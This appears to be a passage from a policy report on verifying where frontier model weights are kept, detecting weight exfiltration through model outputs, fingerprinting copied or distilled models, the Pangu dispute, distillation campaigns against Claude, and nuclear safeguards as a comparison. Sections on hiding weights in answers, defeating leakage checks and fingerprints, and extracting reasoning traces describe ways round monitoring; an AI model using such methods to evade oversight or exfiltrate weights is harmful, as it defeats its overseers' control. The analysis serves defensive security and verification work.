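The free-speech objection is strongest against requiring a license to publish, because that is a prior restraint, which US courts rarely allow. The closest precedents concern encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in favor of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption source code without an export license. The full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any new decision. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

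Model weights may not receive the same protection as source code, because people can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read trillions of numbers as an argument or an explanation. The government could argue that it is regulating what the file does. A developer could reply that researchers study weights directly and publish them as part of scientific work. Courts have not settled the question. The free-speech objection has much less force against a rule on confidential sales to a foreign buyer or on renting out chips, because neither involves publication.

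Strict controls on hosted models can also push users toward open ones. The Lawfare article argues that the Fable 5 ban damaged trust among users around the world even after the government reversed it. It cites advice from Palantir, an American defense contractor, that customers use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate." Customers who follow that advice have a copy of the model that no provider can monitor or switch off and no export authority can recall.

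## Checking that weights stay where they are declared to be

A government could license a closed model on the condition that the developer lists the sites that hold the weights and declares that no copy exists anywhere else. Inspectors can visit the sites to check that they hold the weights, but they can support the claim that no other copy exists only indirectly, by showing that a copy is unlikely to have left those sites.

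The value of this evidence depends on who might break the rule. A developer that fears theft wants its protections to work, so it has good reason to keep accurate logs. But a developer or government that secretly sends the weights to an ally controls the logs and employs the guards. Most published work on protecting weights deals with theft.

### A register of copies

The register has to begin during training, because a checkpoint from near the end of a run is almost as useful as the finished model. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint of the model with 2 trillion weights every six hours during a 90-day run. The run produces 360 files of at least 2 terabytes each, and a register of finished models would list only the last one. Deploying the model creates more copies. If each group of 32 chips holds one, a site with 50,000 chips holds about 1,560 copies, and the number changes whenever servers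 start or stop.

The register also needs a rule for modified versions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, describes several kinds that companies use internally, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behavior. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 includes an inventory of its models, but according to the essay, the inventory appears to group such versions under the parent model's name. A register of copies would instead need an entry for each file.

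Inspectors can use hashes to confirm that a file at a site is the one in the register, without taking the weights away, as long as both sides trust the machine that computes the hash. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, suggest a "model ledger" with a hash for every checkpoint. Each time a server loads a model, it would compute the model's hash and look it up in the ledger. The ledger would be a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries together in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash remains. Any change to an entry changes that final hash. A developer that sent the final hash to a foreign inspectorate every day could not secretly rewrite old entries.

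A ledger doesn't show files that the developer never entered. A search by hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single weight produces a completely different hash.

### Keys and limits on outgoing data

A developer can encrypt stored weights and divide the decryption key so that several people have to cooperate to unlock them. Companies already require more than one person for some sensitive steps. Anthropic, for example, listed two-party authorization among the protections it introduced in May 2025. Two governments could each hold part of the key to a model, though this is only an idea so far. Neither could then load a stored copy onto new servers without the other knowing. But each would also give its rival the power to stop its most valuable models from being loaded.

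Chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, so a shared key protects a working copy only if no one can read the weights from the chip's memory. A developer that had unencrypted weights at any point during training could also have saved a copy before the shared key existed.

Limits on outgoing data rely on the file being large. If a site can send out only 1 megabit a second, the 2-terabyte file takes 185 days to leave. But a site that serves customers has to send them answers. A site with 50,000 chips sends 1.25 gigabits a second, at the earlier rate of about 3 megabits a second for each group of 128 chips. That traffic adds up to the size of the whole file in about three and a half hours.

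Experts consulted for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are plausible for different sites, because a strict limit is easy to apply where a developer only stores weights and much harder where it runs a popular service.

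### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study also introduced the scale that companies and researchers now use to compare protections. For each level, it lists measures that should suffice against a certain class of attacker, based on the literature and on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry, government and related fields. The measures for security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs.

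| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on monitored servers, never on personal devices | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult | Two |
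| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; protected logs | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | Eight |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. At the top, their views ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An SL4 rating is therefore a judgment about what ought to work, with no measured failure rate.

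In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. It called for research on devices that could run a model for customers without exposing the weights, and expected that reaching SL5 would require help from national security agencies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published the first revision of a standard for SL5 data centers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Government help complicates an agreement between rivals, because the agencies best able to protect the weights from foreign spies belong to the state that the other side suspects of passing them on.

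The scale covers only part of what a developer might want to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company could aim to protect its weights at SL4 and its research methods at a lower level, though anyone who obtains the weights can learn some of the methods from them.

### What laboratories have reached

Companies seldom publish enough for an outsider to assign them a security level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists the security of model weights among their common elements. An inspector, however, needs to know whether a company has done what its policy says it will do.

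The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were completing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3, which would protect weights against criminals and disloyal employees but not against states with greater resources. Neither assessment is based on an inspection.

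The most detailed public information is about Anthropic. Its 2025 protections, designed to stop thieves who do not work for a state, included limits on outgoing data. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforced these limits through its network, whereas SL4 requires hardware to enforce them. An intruder who takes over the network's software may be able to remove a limit enforced only in software. The essay also credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run.

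The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details of the company's plans, partly to avoid informing attackers. All full-time employees and the board receive the complete text. Withholding details from the public is a sensible precaution against theft, but a foreign inspector would need them, and they would also show hackers from the inspector's country what they had to overcome.

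In April 2026, a group of unauthorized users used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company began a limited release. The essay describes access to the model but does not report that any weights left, so a declaration that every copy was at a listed site could have remained true throughout.

### Looking for weights in a model's answers

Someone who controlled a developer's servers could try to hide parts of the weights in answers sent to customers. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, developed a way to detect this. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each partly at random. The randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so someone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed can reproduce the choices almost exactly.

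A gateway between the servers and the customers records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server runs a trusted copy of the model on a random sample of these records, using the same seeds. It scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it, and security staff investigate large discrepancies.

As with repeated training steps, the scores have to allow for small rounding differences, which affected the choice of only about 2 percent of tokens in the experiments. The check takes less hardware time than producing the answers, because the verification server can process a complete answer in one pass. For short texts, this typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently.

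The researchers took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters wrote answers of up to 500 tokens. The researchers did not simulate a theft. Instead they calculated the most information that any thief could get past the check. If the verification server would accept any of $|A_t|$ tokens at position $t$, an answer contains at most this many hidden bits:

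$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

The term is zero where the server would accept only one token. For the largest model, the total was less than 0.5 percent of what the same traffic could carry if it were unchecked. A thief avoiding detection would therefore need at least 200 times as long to steal the weights.

It is less clear how often the check raises false alarms. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1 percent, its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent, and the text of its results gives no single figure. For the main result, the researchers considered only settings that label fewer than 0.5 percent of tokens suspicious. If the verification server checked a million tokens a day, it would raise 10,000 false alarms at a rate of 1 percent and 100 at a rate of 0.01 percent. The sample was also small for estimating such a low rate. Each model wrote at most 250,000 tokens, so a rate of 0.01 percent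 would mean at most 25 false alarms per model.

The leakage limit is cautious in assuming that an accomplice outside knows the seed and can reproduce the model's probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues derive a limit of little more than 0.02 bits per token under stricter conditions, including a secret seed, and with 2 percent of tokens leaving a choice between two options. They call this a very simplified picture and leave open how much a thief could gain from carefully chosen prompts.

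The method depends on several assumptions about the site:

- The gateway handles all outgoing messages and records them correctly.
- Nobody can tamper with the verification server or predict which answers it will check.
- A trusted source generates the seeds.
- The weights have no other way out, such as a stolen drive or signals in the timing of the answers.

Commercial services differ from the experiment in size and technique. Many use a small model to draft several tokens at once, which a larger model then accepts or rejects. Some versions of this technique would allow more leakage unless the verification server also checked the small model.

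Inspectors could use a similar comparison to confirm that a site runs the registered weights. *DiFR*, a companion paper, tested this on open models and reports almost perfect detection of a version with heavily rounded weights from 300 tokens of output. Whoever runs the test needs a trusted copy of the weights. For a closed model, this again raises the question of who may hold that copy.

### Whether 200 days is long enough

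The estimate of 200 days applies to a model of 1 terabyte at a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. Without the check, all the weights could leave in about a day. (The paper writes "Gb", which usually means gigabits, but the calculation works only with gigabytes.)

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. By the time a thief had collected the whole file through a slow leak, anyone could probably download a model of similar ability, so the thief would have gained little. The delay also gives security staff months to discover the intruder by other means.

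The margin disappears at busier sites. The site with 50,000 chips would send out more than 13 terabytes a day. Slowing the theft 200-fold would extend it from three and a half hours to about 30 days, well within the four months. The check limits leakage to a share of the traffic, so the protection weakens as the service grows, unless the model grows as fast.

The four-month lag also depends on other developers continuing to publish strong models. If governments restricted open releases and large training runs, a closed model would keep its lead longer, and a thief would have more time to extract its weights before open models caught up. A leakage rate that is harmless today could then be unacceptable.

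### When the holder sends the weights

If the holder secretly transfers the weights, records that only the holder controls are of very little use. The table shows what each measure could still contribute.

| Measure | Status | Evidence of a secret transfer by the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | Companies keep partial inventories; a register open to foreign inspectors is only proposed | Contradictions with other records |
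| Hashes | In use for checking files; proposed for a register of copies | Attempts to rewrite old entries |
| Jointly held keys | Two-person approval is in use within companies; control by two governments is only proposed | Each request to unlock a stored copy |
| Limits on outgoing data | In use at Anthropic | Unusual traffic, if the other side helps run the equipment |
| Repeating a sample of answers | Tested on models of up to 30 billion parameters | Little, because the holder controls the servers and seeds |
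| Sealed equipment | Chips with protected memory are on sale; sealed custody of weights is only proposed | Broken seals, if the other side applied them |
| Access logs | In use | Little, unless the other side receives them immediately |
| Staff interviews | Proposed for AI agreements; could start soon | Testimony or conflicting accounts |
| Visits to licensed recipients | In use for chips; proposed for weights | Undeclared copies at a known recipient |

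The measures that still work depend on something the holder cannot produce alone, such as the other government's part of a key, a seal applied by that government's inspectors, or an employee willing to talk. Equipment under joint control is the strongest option for copies that are still inside the facility. It cannot show whether a copy left before the inspectors installed it, so if an agreement covers an existing model, no later inspection can rule out that a copy had already left.

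A holder that controls the building can also carry the weights out on a portable drive instead of sending them over the network. Guards could search everyone who leaves, as inspectors once checked vehicles leaving missile factories, but a drive that fits in a pocket is harder to find than a missile.

Scher and Thiergart propose that interviews be held in a neutral country, with guarantees of safety for the employees, and that whistleblowers receive asylum. These measures are still less likely to expose a transfer of weights than a training run, because fewer people need to know about a transfer. If each person who knows had a 2 percent chance of revealing the secret, independently of the others, a training run known to 500 people would almost certainly come to light, while a transfer known to five would have about a 10 percent chance of being revealed.

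Protection against theft can make this worse. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Fewer employees could then steal the weights, but fewer might notice if their employer gave the weights away.

Strong security still helps because, if weights turn up abroad, it makes a holder that sent them less credible when it claims they were stolen. The claim is easy to believe if the site was at SL2 but harder to believe if it was at SL4, where only a few states could have stolen them. Reporting rules need to cover both theft and deliberate transfer. Anthropic's June policy proposal (2026) counts the "unauthorized exfiltration" of weights as a critical incident, but that wording would not cover a transfer that a company's own management had approved.

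The prospects are better when the suspected sender is a company and its own government is checking. The government can seize computers, question employees under oath and demand records from network operators and banks. Foreign inspectors have these powers only if the host state grants them, and a state that ordered the transfer is very unlikely to grant them.

### Searching for one extra copy

Random sampling works well on a model's answers because a thief has to hide data in many of them. If 1 percent of the answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of those answers.

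An illicit copy of the weights, however, may occupy a single drive. If one drive among 100,000 contains the copy, the 229 inspections that had a 90 percent chance of exposing a large training run find it only about 0.2 percent of the time:

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{229} \approx 0.0023$$

For a 90 percent chance of finding the copy, inspectors would have to examine 90,000 of the 100,000 drives. Repeating the smaller inspection every month for ten years would raise the chance to only about 24 percent, even if the copy stayed among the 100,000 drives the whole time. These figures also assume that inspectors would recognize the file, which they could not do if the holder had encrypted it.

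Inspectors could narrow the search to places where someone could run the model. Suppose a country has 10,000 groups of chips large enough for that, and one of them runs the illicit copy. Inspectors who visited 229 groups would have about a 2.3 percent chance of finding it, which is ten times better than searching drives but still poor. They would also miss a copy that its owner was storing for later. A tip from an informant or an unexplained order for hardware would help far more than a larger sample.

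### Keeping the model at a few sites

Governments may care less about where the weights are than about what people do with them. They might, for example, want to ensure that nobody uses a model to design weapons. Scher and Thiergart argue that monitoring all use of a model depends on keeping its weights at a few secured sites. Each running copy must also have the agreed oversight.

The security at those sites has to hold even against the developer and the host country. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart rated such security moderately feasible and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. Countries would probably have to cooperate on the security itself, because the host could otherwise weaken it from within.

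The risk of losing a copy of the weights depends heavily on how many sites hold one. If each site has a 2 percent chance of losing a copy in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent for three sites and about 45 percent for thirty. Each license for a foreign recipient to hold the weights adds at least one site, and usually another government that could interfere with the protections. Hosted access adds no sites, although the provider then has to monitor what customers do.

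Scher and Thiergart also consider ways to let copies of the weights spread without losing track of them. If certain chips were secure enough, a developer could encrypt the weights so that only those chips could decrypt them. More speculatively, a monitored data center could perform a small but essential part of every calculation while other data centers did the rest. All use of the model could then be monitored from that center. This would work only if nobody could reproduce the missing part, and they do not claim that anyone knows how to ensure that.

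## Recognizing a copied or imitated model abroad

If weights have left a declared site, an investigator may still be able to show that a model in another country came from them. How much the investigator can prove depends on access to that model. The investigator can examine the weights directly if they were released openly or found on a seized server. If the model is available only through a commercial service, the investigator can question it but not inspect its weights, and if it runs on a closed military network, the investigator can do neither.

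The new owner will often have changed the file, so its hash will not match the original's. A useful test has to recognize the model despite such changes. Common ones are fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), pruning (deleting parts of the model so that it takes less compute to run), quantization (storing each weight less precisely) and merging (averaging the weights with another model's).

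### Comparing two sets of weights

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. If two developers start with different random weights, their finished weights will not match position by position, even if their models behave alike. A fine-tuned copy starts with another model's finished weights, and its own weights usually stay close to them.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a formal test based on this difference. The test measures how surprising the similarity between two models would be if they had started from independent random weights. The investigator measures the similarity, then randomly reorders the units inside one model and measures again. Reordering does not change what the model computes, and if the models are independent, no order should match better than another. If the actual order matches better than 999 random ones, the p-value is 1 in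 1,000, meaning that independent models would give such a result in only one test in a thousand. This holds whatever data either developer used. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

Someone hiding a copy could defeat a simple comparison by reordering the model's units, so the researchers built a second test that matches units by how they respond to the same text. It works even if the two models have different architectures, and it can show which parts of one came from the other. For example, the researchers used it to trace how Meta had pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It also works when individual layers have been retrained from scratch. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give exact p-values, although its results behaved like exact p-values in the experiments.

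A positive result shows that the models share an origin, but not which came first or whether the second developer had permission. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes an earlier method, MoTHer, that infers which model came first from the number of extreme values in each set of weights. A dated hash in the original developer's register would be stronger evidence.

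Heavy fine-tuning weakens some fingerprints, the measurements that investigators use to identify a model. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two measures based on the parameters fell clearly for some fine-tuned models, while the paper's own method still gave a similarity close to 1 for all of them. *SELF* (2025) fine-tuned Llama2-7B to erase its fingerprint, but the fingerprint was still close to the original when the model's performance had badly deteriorated. *SELF* also tried, with little success, to make the fingerprint resemble that of an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-7B, as someone might do to frame another developer.

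Error rates are harder to establish. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven methods on models the researchers had trained themselves, so their ancestry was known. Three methods that compare weights ranked every related pair above every unrelated one. The other four had a 73 to 99 percent chance of ranking a random related pair above a random unrelated one. But the test included only 24 unrelated pairs. A method that wrongly flags 10 percent of unrelated pairs would still have an 8 percent chance of flagging none of 24 independent pairs. The pairs in this test came from only three original models, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent pairs would be.

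A model with 2 trillion parameters is about 67,000 times larger than the models in that experiment, which had about 30 million. *AttnDiff* (2026) tests a fingerprint in more realistic cases, on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The fingerprint is based on the models' attention, the mechanism that relates words in a text to each other. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than those that export rules are meant to control.

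### Asking the suspect model questions

When a company offers a model only as a service, investigators can compare its answers with those of the original. Model Provenance Testing (Nikolic and colleagues, 2025; also described in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*) measures how often the suspect model and the original predict the same next token, then compares the original with control models known to be unrelated in the same way. If the controls agree with the original 45 to 55 percent of the time and the suspect agrees 70 percent of the time, the suspect is probably related.

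The conclusion's reliability depends on the choice of controls, because a suspect model can look like a copy even if no one copied the original's weights. The two developers may have used the same public data, or one may have trained on the other model's answers. The provider might also be forwarding questions to the original model and presenting the answers as its own.

Developers can make copies easier to recognize by training the model, before its weights leave their control, to give unusual answers to secret questions. They can later put the same questions to a suspect model. Suppose there are 20 questions, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to each. The chance of at least five matches is then about 1.5 in 100 billion, so the evidence would be overwhelming even if further training had erased three-quarters of the planted answers. The developer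 should deposit a hash of the questions and answers beforehand, so that skeptics can't object that it found odd answers in the suspect model and claimed afterwards to have planted them.

*EverTracer* (2025) reports that certain older marking methods failed completely after further fine-tuning. *CTCC* (2025) describes a mark that depends on a combination of statements across several turns of a conversation, which makes it harder to trigger by accident. The researchers fine-tuned the marked models on up to 52,000 examples and pruned them by 10 or 20 percent. They found that their mark withstood merging better than the alternatives, and that a rival method, ProFlingo, held up poorly under pruning.

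Later tests are harsher. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports tests that removed up to half of a model's weights, and others that stored the weights in as few as 4 bits each. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports merging marked models with others in steps, down to mixtures with only a tenth from the marked model. All these tests are still mild compared with what a state could do. Even at 500 tokens each, 52,000 examples come to 26 million tokens, while developers train large models on trillions.

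Marks are also of little use when the holder itself sends the weights abroad, because it knows the secret questions and can hand over an unmarked copy. A foreign inspectorate could rely on a mark only if it had helped to plant the mark and knew that no earlier copy existed.

### The Pangu dispute

On June 30, 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released a language model called Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub suggesting that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The paper's anonymous author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost.

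The paper's main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters. The correlation measured how similarly the parameters were distributed, not whether individual weights matched. The author also found a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team.

On July 5, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built the model by further training another manufacturer's model. It said that the architecture contained important innovations and that this was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That could explain the copyright notice, because developers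 often reuse published code without using the weights that go with it.

The correlation of 0.927 between Pangu's figures and Qwen's is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. It means that one model's figures account for about 86 percent of the variation in the other's. But if the figures rise or fall with depth in most models of this kind, two independent models will also correlate strongly. The correlation therefore means little until someone shows how rarely unrelated models reach it, and comparing a handful of them cannot support a claim that only one in a thousand would. Pangu also has 72 billion parameters and Qwen 14 billion, so a claim of copying should identify which parts of Pangu came from Qwen.

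Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Huawei denied the accusation, and the public evidence did not settle whether it had used Qwen's weights, even though both sets of weights were freely available and the case was easy to investigate. Matching the units of the two models would have been a better test, and Huawei could have answered the accusation with checkpoints from the start of its training run.

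### Extraction through hosted access

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a developer imitate that model without having its weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

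Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts, which looked harmless individually but were all aimed at the same narrow skills. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns. Anthropic linked the accounts to companies using network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

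Later claims described a larger scale. In June, Anthropic told senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five. The counts cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

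| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Much of this traffic was aimed at Claude's reasoning traces, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning into the answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, presented Claude's answers to customers as its Kimi model's, and saved at least some of them for training.

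A provider can count requests but cannot see how the answers are used. It also misses some of the trade in those answers. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that such purchases are hard to stop because the conversations came from legitimate accounts. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text that distillers extract by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but that figure covers only what the company can observe.

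### Accusations and replies

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

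On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and claims that the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no factual or legal basis. According to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry had taken a similar line in the earlier dispute over Kimi K3, when it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's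 Question*).

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the American advisory provided no evidence. The advisory lists which models each company allegedly used, but some of the dates don't fit. It states that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, or they may have treated several campaigns as one.

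The advisory also claims that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which gave up. The government may have had other sources, such as resellers or intercepted messages. Still, the two American accounts differ on the most prominent case, and outsiders can't check either because neither Anthropic nor the agencies published the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. Its detailed account makes large-scale extraction likely, but a rival government cannot repeat the analysis.

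### Why rules on weights and compute miss it

A rule on weights does not cover distillation because no weights are transferred, and the American rule of January 2025 left hosted access unrestricted. The Remote Access Security Act would cover more, and Fortune (2026) reports that the accusations against Alibaba revived interest in it. Investigators enforcing such a law would have to establish who was behind an account, which is difficult because the resellers exist to hide their customers' identities.

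Training on the answers takes little computation. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 1,000 tokens, and a developer used them all to train a model with 95 billion active parameters. By the usual rule of thumb this takes

$$6 \times 95\times10^{9} \times 1.51\times10^{11} \approx 8.6\times10^{22}$$

operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. A thousand H100s could do it in about two and a half days at the earlier rate. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, the total would still be below 1 percent of the threshold.

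The student model also needs its own basic training, which a rule that counts all the compute behind a set of weights would include. In the earlier example, that training took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, so the total would stay well below the limit. The compute that went into the stronger model does not count, although the student benefits from it. Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more important, because companies need advanced chips to distill models at scale. The basic training and later reinforcement learning do need such chips, but the imitation itself needs them much less.

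Lineage tests differ on whether a distilled model is related to its teacher. *Training Leaves Traces* counts distilled models as unrelated, because a student that starts from its own random weights is independent in the sense of the p-value test. *AttnDiff* treats them as derivatives that its fingerprint should recognize. Investigators would have to decide which definition of a derivative a rule uses before they could say whether a model violates it.

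### How much ability distillation transfers

Nobody outside the companies has a reliable measure of the gains. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called them "meaningful" and "substantial", but Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that the company could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic's September report says, without giving figures, that the company's own research found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

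There is some indirect evidence that distillation improved the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted such abilities from American models while developing it. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic cites an American government center that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. But Zhipu also built its own exercises from public data on software flaws, and the rating doesn't show how much each source contributed. To measure the effect of distillation, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the extracted answers and once with an equal amount of other data.

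Distillation probably transfers specific skills more readily than a stronger model's full range of abilities, since the student model learns only from the stronger model's answers. Anthropic disputes that this limits the danger. It reports that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about them, because better reasoning helps with all kinds of tasks. It also warns that the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model.

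### Penalties without recovery

Evidence of copying or distillation can support penalties against the company responsible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened financial sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Cloud companies could refuse to host the model, and customers could avoid it. None of these measures retrieves the weights or removes an ability another model has already learned.

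A government can impose sanctions based on its own intelligence, but an agreement between rivals needs evidence that both sides accept. For stolen weights, a neutral laboratory could compare the two models and publish a p-value. The laboratory would need access to the original weights, which is a serious risk for a closed model unless the comparison runs on sealed equipment. For distillation, the provider would have to show its customer records to outsiders.

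The threat of penalties mainly deters developers who want to sell or publish the model. Suppose investigators recognize 90 percent of the copies they examine. A company that offers its copy to the public runs a 90 percent risk of exposure. If a state keeps its copy secret and investigators have a 5 percent chance of examining it, the risk falls to 4.5 percent.

Anthropic once saw what appeared to be military use. A person it considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army asked Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of one individual, including video from cameras outside army facilities in Chengdu. Anthropic saw the request only because Moonshot had forwarded it to Claude, so it would not see requests that an army made to its own copy of a model on a closed network.

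Investigators would then depend on informants, intercepted documents or a stolen copy of the suspect file. With the file, an intelligence agency could run the same comparison of weights in private. But the other state would learn from a published result that someone had broken into its network, so the agency might prefer to keep the source and the proof secret.

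## Nuclear safeguards on plants and on exports

International rules against the spread of nuclear weapons cover both production and transfers, which governments verify very differently. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the plants where these states use nuclear material. To control nuclear exports, governments rely mostly on their own licensing offices and intelligence agencies.

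*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how nuclear verification works and how often it has failed. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, two years before he led the study of six verification layers.

### Accounting for declared material

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the explosive material. Baker notes that designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. The IAEA therefore concentrates on the material.

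Each state must declare every site that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste facilities. Plant operators keep accounts of what they hold, the state reports them to the IAEA, and inspectors check them. At the end of each period, the unexplained difference is

$$M = B + R - S - E$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the start, $R$ is what the plant received, $S$ is what it shipped out, and $E$ is the stock measured at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 420 should have 80 left. If the measured stock is only 72, somebody has to explain the missing 8 kilograms.

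The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as its estimate of how much nuclear material a state needs for one weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosion. Baker reports that critics think a weapon could be made with between an eighth and half as much. If they are right, a state could divert enough for a bomb without reaching the amount that inspectors aim to detect.

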